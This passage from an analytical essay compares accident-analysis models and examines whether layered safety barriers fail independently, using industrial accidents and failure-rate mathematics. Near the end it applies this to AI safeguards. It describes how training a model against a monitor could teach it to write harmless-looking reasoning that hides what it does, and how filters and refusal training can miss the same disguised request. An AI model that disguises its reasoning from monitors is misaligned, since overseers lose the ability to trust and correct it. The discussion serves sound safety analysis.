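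The landings also show that a barrier can be a but-for cause of an accident by working as intended, which Hopkins's reply leaves out. He writes that the accident would not have occurred if any one of the barriers had worked as intended. At Warsaw, the protection against using reversers in the air did work as intended, and the pilots lost a means of stopping as a result, much as two sound protections led both aircraft to descend at Überlingen.

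A defender of the Swiss cheese model could correctly say that the reversers were a barrier against running off the runway, and that this barrier had a hole on wet days. But the hole was the other protection, the software that kept the reversers shut in flight, working as intended. An inspector who checked the software only for that function would have found nothing wrong, and might have recommended a stricter test of whether the plane had landed, which could have made the overrun more likely. Studying these barriers one at a time can therefore lead to bad advice, and Reason's defenders do not solve that problem in their replies.

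The Moscow accident also involved feedback. The pilots acted on a mistaken belief about the reversers, and their action made the aircraft go faster, which gave them even more reason to want to stop. A control loop can show this because it includes what the pilots believed and how the aircraft responded, and a row of slices has no place for either. So the objection that layered pictures leave out feedback also holds, at least for the drawings people use.

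By contrast, the criticisms about fixed order and falling dominoes mostly don't apply to the 1997 version. A model without loops can still work well for accidents without loops. For example, if nobody marks the correct side before an operation and nobody checks the records, an investigator can learn a lot by asking about each omission separately.

### Leveson and Hollnagel on each other's models

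Leveson's 2020 paper is mainly an attack on Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal that safety work should study what goes right as well as what goes wrong. In it she argues that FRAM is another linear model. In her view, functional resonance describes how one event leads to another, so it belongs "in the arrow" between events. Replacing component failures with variations in performance changes what the arrows stand for, but the model still describes a sequence of events ending in a loss.

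She also accuses Hollnagel of switching between meanings of "linear." He calls outcomes nonlinear when they are out of proportion to their causes, but he also presents resonance as an alternative to linear causality. Leveson replies that the two senses are unrelated. This is her best point against him, because a one-way chain of causes can still produce a disproportionate effect, as when a dropped match burns down a forest.

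Leveson's claim that FRAM is linear is weaker. Under her definition, a linear model has to leave out any effect of B on A. FRAM allows such effects, because the output of a later function can be an input or a control for an earlier one. The events of a particular day form a sequence in a FRAM analysis, but they also do in a STAMP analysis of an accident. Leveson says that she has no experience with FRAM and could not find a published example for a complex real system. By then the FRAM study of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was nine years old, though she might not have thought it complex enough.

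Hollnagel has listed STAMP with the domino and Swiss cheese models among those that are usually linear and based on simple causality, with one thing causing another. He seems to object to explaining accidents by causes at all, or at least by definite ones, rather than to any lack of feedback, since STAMP consists largely of control loops. Leveson readily accepts this charge. She writes that if effects did not follow from causes, the world would be random, and it would be unethical to let people depend on a system whose hazards she could not explain.

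Hollnagel is right about STAMP in one respect. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that a new model has to include the traditional chain of failure events and go beyond it. STAMP therefore allows one-way chains as a simple case of a more general model. FRAM does too, since an analyst using it need not find a loop. Neither author has changed position, and another of Leveson's 2026 papers again contrasts her approach with Safety-II, this time mainly for health care.

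Leveson calls a model linear when it lacks control, and Hollnagel when it lacks the variability of ordinary work, which in each case is what their own model was designed to add. Used this way, "linear" means little more than "old-fashioned". Leveson would prefer "sequential" but thinks it is too late to change an established term. It would be more informative to ask whether an analyst can use a model to show two parts affecting each other, or a part that does harm while working properly. Analysts can show both with FRAM and with STAMP, but neither with the Swiss cheese model's row of slices.

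## What changes when the same accident is analysed with different models

An analyst can draw a feedback loop in STAMP or FRAM but not in the Swiss cheese model's row of slices. This difference matters to investigators only if people who use STAMP or FRAM find causes, or recommend remedies, that users of other methods miss. A few researchers have looked into this by applying two or more methods to the same accident.

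### The derailment at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007 an express passenger train derailed near Grayrigg, in north-west England, as it ran over a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously hurt. Britain's independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that the bars holding the two movable rails apart had failed one after another. One rail then moved out of place, and the wheels ran into a narrowing gap and climbed over the rails.

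An inspection five days earlier should have caught the damage. The local track section manager had volunteered to combine it with an inspection of his own, partly because staff and time on the track were short, and he forgot to check the points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. RAIB also found that Network Rail, the company that runs the track, did not fully understand what maintenance the points needed.

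Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, applied three methods to RAIB's report. Underwood used STAMP and a method that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted from the Swiss cheese model. Waterson used AcciMap. They then exchanged results and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| | ATSB method | AcciMap | STAMP |
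|---|---|---|---|
| Main findings | Few individual errors but many poor working conditions and weak controls, often due to Network Rail's approach to maintenance | Senior managers' decisions about risk and maintenance affected many activities below them | Gaps in coordination: maintenance teams had no training in one important setting of the points, and the signalling system could not detect the failure |
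| What was missing | How poor feedback influenced managers | The same, and the role of national government | Whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had raised the risk |
| Time taken | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | Longest |
| Form of the result | One chart | One chart | Several documents, some mainly text |

The findings overlap a good deal. For instance, the ATSB chart also includes training for the points teams, under-reported faults, and a maintenance engineer whom nobody told about the missed inspection. The last two are failures of feedback. But neither the ATSB chart nor the AcciMap showed how missing information affected managers' decisions, which STAMP requires an analyst to examine.

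Underwood and Waterson conclude that all three methods apply systems thinking and that the Swiss cheese model is still a viable way to analyse accidents. They suggest the ATSB method for working investigators and STAMP for researchers, who have more time and less need to explain their results to outsiders.

This conclusion is stronger for the ATSB method than for the Swiss cheese model itself. The ATSB took the format of its charts from AcciMap, including the arrows that show which factors influenced which. An investigator who had only Reason's slices would have to supply those connections, because the drawing doesn't show them. Underwood also added a sixth level to the usual five, for the regulator, as the ATSB had done in some of its own investigations.

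The study was also unlikely to reveal large differences. All three analyses used the same finished report, so neither analyst could use a method to uncover evidence that RAIB had not collected. Underwood carried out two of the three, and anything he noticed with one method could have helped him with the other. He and Waterson acknowledge that ideally each of them would have applied every method independently, but they lacked the resources.

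### An approach to Oslo

Herrera and Woltjer went back for more evidence in *Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis* (2009). They studied a Norwegian Air Shuttle Boeing 737 that came dangerously low on its way into Oslo in February 2003. The approach controller asked the crew to change to the control tower's radio frequency. The crew acknowledged the request but did not change at once. Nineteen seconds after the request, the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway failed, and the tower's warning went out on a frequency the crew were not yet using.

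The aircraft descended to 460 feet above the ground, 1,100 feet lower than it should have been at that distance from the runway. The crew had not noticed how low they were, and broke off the approach because they were still in cloud and drifting sideways. They later landed normally. Norway's accident investigators attributed the incident mainly to the pilots' incorrect mental picture of where the aircraft was and how it was moving.

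The first method, STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting), gives each person or machine a row on a timeline. The analyst places their actions along it and links them with arrows. Herrera and Woltjer call the method multi-linear because it shows several chains of events side by side. Using their STEP diagram, they identified three safety problems: the aircraft and the tower were not in contact, the two pilots had swapped roles without coordinating, and neither pilot knew how low they were.

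For the FRAM analysis, the analysts described 19 functions and asked what made each one vary. The incident report said little about normal work, so they interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers. They attributed the late change of frequency to the way captains and much less experienced copilots tend to work together. The runway had also been changed late on this flight, and they learned that pilots had formal limits on accepting such a change, while tower controllers had no such limits. Their new recommendations included having the tower contact the approach controller whenever an expected aircraft fails to call, and training pilots and controllers together.

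Herrera and Woltjer conclude that STEP helps to show what happened, while FRAM also helps to show how and why it happened. They add that others would need to analyse several more incidents before anyone could generalise from this result.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from FRAM and how much from the interviews. FRAM helped by prompting the questions, but an investigator looking at a STEP diagram would also have seen that the crew took 86 seconds to change frequency, and could have asked them why. The proposed call from the tower is a natural remedy for the first problem on the STEP diagram, too. And the comparison was not neutral, since Herrera and Woltjer were helping to develop FRAM and Hollnagel commented on their work.

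### Comparisons on a design

Hindsight can help every method in studies of past accidents. The Electric Power Research Institute avoided this problem with a blind comparison of STPA and older methods on a nuclear plant design, which is better evidence than the Grayrigg or Oslo studies.

Comparisons that count scenarios, like the one on the blood gas analyser, are harder to interpret because each method divides up the same dangers differently. In a failure mode analysis, an engineer goes through the components and asks how each could fail. In STPA, the engineer goes through the commands. One stuck valve might appear in several STPA scenarios, and a single STPA scenario, such as cooling water that stops too soon, might cover a dozen component faults.

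Few studies have compared STPA with FRAM, so there is even less evidence for choosing between these two systemic methods than for choosing between them and older methods.

### Whether analysts agree with each other

Two people may reach different conclusions about an accident even when they use the same method. Unless researchers measure how often that happens, they can't tell whether a difference between two analyses comes from the methods or from the people. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), only three earlier studies had assessed the reliability or accuracy of systemic methods.

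In one of them, Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Analysts who used CAST, the procedure for investigating accidents with STAMP, agreed on 65% of the causal factors, and those who used AcciMap agreed on 38%. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%, far below the agreement within either one. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of method changes what people find. But some of the mismatch may come from different labels, since CAST leads analysts to describe a factor as a flaw in control or feedback, while an AcciMap might show the same factor as a decision or a consequence.

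The 2023 study was much larger. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed a 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. After training, they spent an hour on each of three methods under exam conditions, and did the same again four weeks later. The methods were AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of the tasks people and machines perform. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, then those of ten experienced participants with one another. They scored agreement as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship, 0.8 is strong and 1 is perfect.

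| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one's own analysis four weeks earlier (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Agreement with other analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

None of these scores is strong, and the exercise was easier than a real investigation because the researchers gave participants a list of contributory factors. With AcciMap, participants only had to place each factor at a level of the system and draw links between factors. They placed the factors fairly consistently, but on average only 36% of the links they drew the second time matched ones they had drawn a month earlier. Between two different analysts, the typical figure was 27%.

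That result is awkward for systemic methods, because their advocates say older methods miss the connections between factors. If an investigator would draw mostly different connections next month, it is risky to base a costly recommendation on one of them. In another of the earlier studies, Igene, Johnson and Long had three teams draw AcciMaps of the same healthcare case, and the teams also differed, finding 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed less about factors high in the organisation than about those close to the event.

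Analysts agreed with one another most when they used CAST, and the researchers recommend it for people who work alone or in small teams. The study's set-up may partly explain this result. Participants received a finished control structure and had only 17 factors to assign, compared with 37 for AcciMap. In a real investigation, analysts would have to build the control structure themselves and would probably build different ones. The study also did not include a method based on the Swiss cheese model, so it doesn't show that older methods are any more reliable.

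### What working investigators use

Researchers have favoured systemic methods for years, but most investigators have not taken them up. For *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, the doctoral thesis that included the Grayrigg comparison, Underwood (2013) interviewed 42 safety professionals to find out why. Investigators were busy and thought systemic methods took a lot of time and training. Some worked in organisations where they could not choose the method, and others had little contact with researchers. Consultants were wary of trying an unfamiliar method on a live case when they had to establish credibility with a client.

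Underwood also had six trainee investigators work through a simulated accident and then analyse their evidence with STAMP. They found the method too hard to use and its diagrams unsuited to their needs. Six trainees is a small group, and people usually struggle with a method the first time. But the complaint about diagrams matches the Grayrigg study, and Leveson herself accepts that STAMP does not lend itself to a simple picture of an accident.

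For *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods in safety*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) held interviews and focus groups with 29 experts, mostly from industry. Researchers preferred comprehensive, systemic methods. Practitioners wanted something easy to use, with ready-made categories and clear guidance. Incident investigators and safety managers wanted a method that was comprehensive but also practical and structured. In an exercise about maintenance on a railway line, people with and without experience of FRAM traced how variations in one task might affect others. But some did not understand the ideas behind the method, and others thought it slow and complicated.

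Ready-made categories matter to practitioners because practitioners have to compare accidents. A railway company that wants to know whether missed inspections are becoming more common needs its investigators to record them the same way each time. A researcher studying one derailment in depth doesn't need that consistency, and can also spend twice as long on the analysis.

The comparisons so far give investigators little reason to change methods, although it is possible, as Underwood worries, that those who rely on outdated theories may be making ineffective recommendations. For the Grayrigg accident, a method investigators could learn from the ATSB's published guidance produced much the same findings as STAMP in half the time. Many of the alternatives also have few published uses beyond one or two cases. Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Accidents*, reviewed methods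 from many fields and found that sequential, epidemiological and systemic methods differ in how quickly people can apply them and how much they gain by doing so.

Underwood wants to narrow the gap between research and practice, but not close it entirely. He recommends that researchers and practitioners work together, and that investigators use systemic methods alongside others.

### A fairer test

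Most comparisons end with an opinion of the methods. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) used expert judgement to compare eight methods, with the Uber collision as an example. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes a European Commission project in which teams applied methods to chemical accidents and assessed the methods' strengths and weaknesses. Such opinions help show whether a method is clear and practical, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its recommendations prevent accidents. A method that produces more factors can easily look better than it is, because each extra factor takes time to check and a company can act on only some of them.

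A fairer test would assign investigators to methods at random, with several teams for each method, so that the organisers could see whether teams using different methods differed more than teams using the same one. Each team would get equal training in its own method and would not know which method the organisers expected to do best. All teams would have the same number of hours. If a Swiss cheese analysis takes half as long as STAMP, the team using it should be free to spend the remaining time interviewing more people.

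The teams should also be able to ask for evidence. In the Grayrigg comparison, everyone worked from one report, so it could not show whether one method was better at helping analysts decide where to look. In the Oslo comparison, the analysts gathered extra evidence mainly for one of the two methods. An organiser could keep a large file of documents and interviews and release items only when a team requested them. Someone could then rewrite all the recommendations in the same plain language, so that judges could not identify the method from words such as "constraint" or "resonance".

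Judges can still be wrong about what would prevent an accident, so the test should include predictions. Teams could analyse a working railway or hospital, rank the thirty scenarios that worried them most, and seal their lists. A year or two later, the organisers would check how many of the incidents since then were on each list. Limiting the lists to thirty scenarios would stop a team from winning by listing everything.

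This design would favour simple methods, because major accidents are rare and most of the incidents would be minor ones, which tend to have simple causes. Managers also could not responsibly ignore a serious warning for two years, and if acting on it prevented the incident, the team that gave the warning might lose a point.

Testing the methods on old designs avoids both problems. Organisers could choose plants, aircraft or medical devices that later had serious accidents, and recruit analysts who had never heard of them, as the Electric Power Research Institute did. If analysts found the right scenario in fifteen of twenty designs with one method, and in only five with the others, the difference would be harder to attribute to luck than a single success.

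## Whether layered barriers assume independence

The second objection to layered models is that they assume the barriers are independent. Comparing methods on the same accident cannot settle this objection. Barriers are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. Three alarm clocks on one household circuit are not independent, because a power cut stops them all.

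Leveson has worded this criticism in two ways. In a 2011 passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, she says that "independence of the barriers is assumed". In her 2016 class notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, she says instead that the Swiss cheese model "ignores common cause failures of defenses". In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as the power cut, makes several barriers fail. Omitting dependence is a smaller fault than denying it. How fair either criticism is depends on how people use the layers. Some only draw them, some multiply their failure rates, and some treat independence as a design requirement.

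### Holes in a drawing

Someone who sees only the slices could easily conclude that the holes are independent. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, describes the slices as "randomly-holed", and Leveson also saw "some randomness" in whether the holes line up. In real cheese, however, a bubble often runs through several neighbouring slices, so their holes line up.

Reason thought the holes could be related. Larouzee and Le Coze report that one of his 1988 hypotheses about latent failures, which he then called resident pathogens, was that people higher in an organisation can create more of them. For example, a director who halves a maintenance budget can weaken the fire alarm, the sprinklers and the fire doors at once. The fuller drawing in Reason's 1997 book allows for this by placing a single triangle of workplace and organisational factors beneath all the slices.

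Hopkins makes the same point more directly. If barriers were independent and each rarely failed, he writes, the chance of them all failing at once would be exceedingly small. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that people believed were in place were not, rather than because something extremely improbable has occurred. He traces their absence to organisational causes, "possibly a small number" of them. If a few causes explain most of the failures, the failures are not independent.

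The charge that layered barriers assume independence is wrong about Reason's own view. It is partly right about the popular drawing, which doesn't show when two holes have the same origin, so a reader cannot tell a coincidence from a common cause. But it is more accurate to say that the drawing ignores dependence between barriers than that it assumes there is none.

Hopkins is right to reply that dependent barriers are not the model's fault, since a drawing doesn't make barriers dependent. But investigators use a model as a reminder of what to look for, and nothing in the plain row of slices points to dependence, so the version with the triangle is the better reminder.

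Dekker had raised a different problem in 2002, when he remarked that layers of defense can support or erode one another. The triangle doesn't address this problem, because it shows the organisation acting on each slice but not the slices acting on each other.

### Multiplying failure rates

An analyst who measures each barrier's failure rate separately and multiplies the rates assumes that the barriers fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the result will make the system look safer than it is. The analyst could avoid the assumption by measuring the second barrier's failure rate only on cases that got past the first, but that rate is harder to measure.

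Reason's drawings contain no failure rates, so this criticism applies to people who calculate with such rates, not to the Swiss cheese model itself. The chemical industry does this openly, in a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, several companies had published papers on their use of LOPA before a 1997 conference agreed that someone should write a book about it. The book came out in 2001.

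A LOPA team analyzes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck level gauge and an overflowing tank. It estimates how often the cause occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. If the result exceeds the risk the company will tolerate, the tank needs another layer or a better one.

*Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a conference paper by the method's originators, promises only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and only if analysts follow "rigid rules" about what counts as a layer. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, calls the independence of those layers a key assumption of the method. The calculation therefore assumes that the layers are independent, which the rules are supposed to ensure.

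### Independence as a rule

AIChE's *LOPA*, an article for practising engineers, gives three fairly strict tests that a safeguard must pass before a team can count it as a layer.

- It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
- It must be independent of the event that started the trouble and of the components of the other layers.
- It must be auditable, so that somebody can check that it still works.

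Suppose the tank has an alarm that reads from the level gauge, and a separate float switch that stops the pump. If the trouble starts with a stuck gauge, the alarm stays silent, so only the float switch counts as a safeguard. If it starts with a valve that sticks open while the gauge is working, the alarm may count too. Primatech makes the general point that a safeguard can qualify for one scenario and not for another, and adds that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common.

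Nuclear regulators make a similar demand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states in its safety requirements for nuclear power plant design that the levels of defense must be independent "as far as is practicable", so that the failure of one level does not weaken the others. The levels run from preventing faults in normal operation to emergency measures outside the plant.

The
words "as far as is practicable" are needed because the levels cannot be fully independent when they share a site, a workforce and usually some of their electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the emergency diesel generators took over. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded nearly all of them. Each reactor had at least two generators, enough to cope if one broke down, but most were low down in buildings near the sea.

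Engineers require barriers to be independent because equipment that looks separate often shares something, so requiring independence does not mean assuming that it already exists. Problems arise when somebody treats the requirement as proof that the plant meets it. A safety case that counts two barriers as independent should identify their separate sensors and power supplies and cite the records of who maintains them.

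Separate components don't guarantee independence, either. Two shutdown valves that share no physical parts would satisfy the independence test as AIChE words it, even if the same overworked crew maintained both. The LOPA rules partly compensate for this because they also set minimum maintenance standards, so a neglected valve should stop counting as a layer once an auditor finds it.

### How independence fails

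Barriers can depend on each other in at least three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

| | What links the barriers | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | One event or decision disables or weakens several of them | Remove the cause, or build a barrier that it cannot reach |
| Shared difficulty | The same cases are hard for all of them | Add a barrier that finds different cases hard |
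| Functional interaction | The working of one barrier changes how another behaves | Redesign how the barriers, and the people who rely on them, fit together |

#### Shared cause: the Bhopal plant

In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas that escaped killed thousands of people. According to Leveson's class notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the flare tower, the vent scrubber and the water curtain did not work. The flare tower was meant to burn escaping gas, the scrubber to neutralise it with caustic soda, and the water curtain to knock it down.

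Multiplying the failure rates of these three devices would have given a misleadingly low chance that all of them would be useless on the same night, because the plant was losing money and its managers had been cutting costs. Workers had disconnected the flare tower to replace a corroded pipe, the scrubber was on standby, and the managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool. The water curtain's failure had a separate origin, since its jets could not reach the height at which the gas came out.

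Leveson adds in her notes that the Swiss cheese model leaves out how systems drift towards higher risk as people seek efficiency and productivity. At Bhopal, for example, several barriers weakened over the same period under the same financial pressure, so an inspector who saw one weakened barrier had grounds to worry about the others. Reason would have called most of these weaknesses latent conditions, so his theory covers them well enough, even though the Swiss cheese drawing doesn't show the connection between them.

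#### Shared difficulty: a crack that returns no echo

In many industries, inspectors check welds with ultrasound, which reflects off cracks inside the metal. A crack sends back a clear echo if it lies across the beam, but very little if it lies edge-on.

Suppose two inspectors from different companies check the same weld on different days with their own instruments, but both scan it from the same angle. They share no budget or power supply, and one inspector's bad day doesn't affect the other. Yet if the first misses a crack that is edge-on to the scan, the second will probably miss it too. If each finds nine in ten cracks overall, the second will find fewer than nine in ten of those the first missed, because those are mostly hard to detect.

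This differs from a shared cause because nothing has happened to either inspector. For any particular weld, their chances of success may even be independent. The dependence appears only when someone pools easy and hard welds to calculate how often both inspectors miss a crack. An auditor who checked that the two companies were separate would not find it. Scanning from a second angle would help more than hiring a third company to repeat the same scan.

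#### Functional interaction: the Gulf of Mexico blowout

Hopkins cites the Gulf of Mexico blowout, the subject of his 2012 book, as an example of barriers that cause each other to fail. In April 2010, oil and gas rose up a well that the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was about to leave, and the resulting explosion killed 11 workers.

The well had several barriers. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. A pressure test would show whether the cement had sealed the well, and the crew watched the flow of fluid for signs of a leak. If these defenses failed, they could close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed.

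The engineers believed the cementing had gone well, so they sent home a team of contractors who were on the rig to evaluate the cement. The pressure test then gave abnormal readings, but the people on the rig found an explanation for them and accepted the result. Over the next hour or so, with the well declared sound, the crew missed signs that it was flowing. By the time they tried to close the blowout preventer, gas was already above it, and the preventer did not seal the well.

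Each of these barriers depended on people, and their confidence in one barrier made them less careful with the next. This is the erosion that Dekker described. No single outside event comparable to a tsunami caused it, and reading a pressure gauge was not especially difficult. A second test of the same sort might not have helped much if the crew had been just as sure of the answer beforehand.

Barriers can also interfere with each other when they are working properly, as the onboard warning system and the air traffic controller did at Überlingen. *Hot cheese*, an article that revises Reason's model for medicine, takes this idea furthest by portraying the layers as active and allowing that more defenses may cause more hazards. For example, a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms in a shift may stop responding quickly to any of them.

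### What a correlation leaves out

Leveson's explicit objection to assuming independence is that barriers can fail from shared causes. This is the easier objection to answer, because an engineer can accept it and keep the layers. In a fault tree, the engineer can add a shared cause, such as a flood or a power cut, as an event connected to everything it disables. If some cases are hard for every barrier, the engineer can run all the barriers on the same set of cases and count how often they all miss. Either way, a figure for how often the barriers fail together largely corrects the calculation.

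The systemic critics' stronger point is about functional interaction, whether or not they present it as a point about independence. Leveson's class notes list "systemic factors (affecting all components and barriers)" and accidents that come from interactions among components as separate entries. Measuring a correlation between failures does not address accidents that come from such interactions.

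One reason is that estimating the correlation between barriers requires counting their failures. In the Warsaw runway accident, the software that blocked the thrust reversers worked as its designers intended, so even a careful record of barrier failures would not include it.

A correlation also doesn't show whether one failure caused the other or something else caused both. The figure would be the same whether trust in the cement spoiled the pressure test, a tired crew did both jobs badly, or a certain kind of well was hard to cement and hard to test. A manager needs to know which it was to prevent the next accident, because resting the crew would do little to correct misplaced trust.

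The figure can also change when somebody alters the barriers. Suppose a factory adds a second inspector to a production line, and the first begins to rely on the second to catch mistakes. The first inspector's failure rate goes up, so the rate the factory measured last year no longer applies. A correlation between the two inspectors' failures, measured after the change, would not show that the first used to be more careful.

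Finally, the usual calculation can't represent a barrier that does harm. It assumes that a loss requires every barrier to fail, and that adding a barrier doesn't change how the others behave. Under those assumptions an extra barrier can at worst be useless, however strongly the failures are correlated, because three barriers can't all fail more often than two of them do. Correlation therefore can't explain the result at Überlingen, where two protections did worse together than either would probably have done alone.

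In principle, a layered model can account for dependence by using different failure rates for each combination of barriers. An engineer who knew that the second inspector made the first careless could include that effect. But somebody has to discover the effect first, and the picture of slices doesn't show it. To find it, an analyst would do better to examine what information each barrier gives the people and machines around it, as both FRAM and STPA require.

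The critics argue mostly from cases, so it is hard to say how often barriers interfere with each other in practice. In a simple plant with a few mechanical safeguards, shared causes may well matter more than functional interaction, and a good LOPA team would catch many of those causes. Functional interaction seems more likely where barriers include people who know about the other barriers, or software that responds to them.

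### "Independent" layers in AI policy

AI policy documents have borrowed defense in depth from engineering, and sometimes the word "independent" with it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, uses a "defence-in-depth model" mainly to organise research topics into risk assessment, development and control. Independence hardly matters there, because nobody is estimating how often all three fail at once.

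The question of independence matters more in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its first edition, in January 2025, described defense in depth as "independent and overlapping layers". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim report published that November, was more cautious. It said that developers use safeguards "in sequence", so that if one fails "the others may still succeed", and it did not describe the safeguards as independent in that passage. Its Swiss cheese diagram has four slices: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to cope with harm.

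The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again uses the word "independent". It defines defense in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", arranged so that if one fails, others "will still be effective". A few paragraphs later, it recommends "layers of independent safeguards", so that other layers "can still prevent harm".

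Layers have to overlap, covering some of the same dangers, for one to back up another. They have to be independent for the failure of one not to affect the others. Even perfect independence means only that the second layer is as likely to work as it was before the first one failed, and that likelihood may be low. "Can still prevent harm" is therefore better wording than "will still be effective".

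The definition is probably best read as a design rule, since it describes layers that a developer "can" implement. But it includes no tests for independence like LOPA's, so a developer following it has to work out what counts as independent. For example, an output filter and a refusal-trained model might run on separate computers and still miss the same disguised request.

Bengio and colleagues' report compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections a good deal although none works perfectly. Even in this example, it is hard to judge whether the layers are independent. Refusal can be a shared cause of failure, since people who refuse a vaccine may also refuse to wear a mask. The measures can also interact functionally, since people who have had the vaccine may stop wearing a mask. They can still be well worth combining, but multiplying their separate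 failure rates could give a misleading combined rate.

Elsewhere in the same edition, Bengio and colleagues do discuss dependence. They list system safety analysis, such as STPA, among the ways to analyse risk, and explain that it highlights both dependencies between components and hazards from interactions between subsystems. In their chapter on technical safeguards, they warn that monitoring can become unreliable if developers optimise a system using the monitor's scores. For example, the system's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

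That warning describes a functional interaction between two safeguards. Developers might train a model to stop producing reasoning that a monitor flags, and then use the same monitor to watch the model after release. They would appear to have two layers, safety training and monitoring. But the training could have taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does, so the monitor would raise fewer alarms about the same behavior.

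## How much protection dependent layers give

Suppose each of two layers fails on one demand in 100, where a demand is any occasion that calls for the layer to act. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the second always fails when the first does, both will fail together once in 100 demands, and the second layer adds no protection. Real pairs usually fall in between, and even a slight tendency to fail together can remove most of the protection the second layer would add if the failures were independent.

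### Correlation and joint failure

If each layer scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, its average score is its probability of failure, p for the first layer and q for the second. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the probability P that they fail together. For independent layers, P equals pq. The difference between P and pq is called the covariance of the scores. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate the joint failure rate of two programs by adding the covariance to the product of the separate rates.

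A correlation, r, is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. To get it, one divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

P = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

For two layers that each fail once in 100 demands, the joint failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.0099r, where r is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the rate, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as high. A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most research, but it matters here because independent layers would so rarely fail together.

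If two layers each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the second fails with probability p + r(1−p) when the first already has. This is close to p + r when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the second layer misses about 11% of what gets past the first, instead of the 1% it would miss if the layers failed independently.

### Cases that are hard for both layers

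Layers can have correlated failures without sharing parts or affecting each other, like the two weld inspectors who scan from the same angle. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of this at NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of all programs teams might write that would fail on it. Later writers call this proportion the input's difficulty.

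The same reasoning works for layers of defense. Suppose that 90% of demands are easy, and each layer fails on 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer fails on 9.1% of those. A layer's average failure rate is still 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. Suppose also that on any particular demand, one layer's failure has no effect on the other. Both then fail on one easy demand in a million, but on about one hard demand in 120. Over all demands, the joint failure rate is

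0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083

This is about eight times the figure for independent layers, yet the correlation is only about 0.07. Hard demands cause 91% of each layer's failures, so when one layer has failed, the other is probably facing a hard demand too, and its chance of failing is about 8%.

The size of the excess follows from a standard result. If a demand has difficulty θ, both layers fail on it with probability θ², so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all demands. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. Here the square of the average is 0.0001, and the variance is

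0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.00073

Together they make 0.00083. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Eckhardt and Lee also warn that a low failure rate doesn't show that programs fail independently. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that a vote among five programs fails less than once in a billion runs. Under their model, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

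Voting also has the problem that if 60% of programs fail on an input, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely. Another layer can still help a little on such an input, because only one layer has to succeed.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. The excess is then the covariance between the two sets of difficulties, which can be negative.

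Suppose that each layer again finds 10% of demands hard, but not the same 10%. Each still fails once in 100 demands on average. No demand is now hard for both, and the joint failure rate is

0.2 × 0.091 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000019
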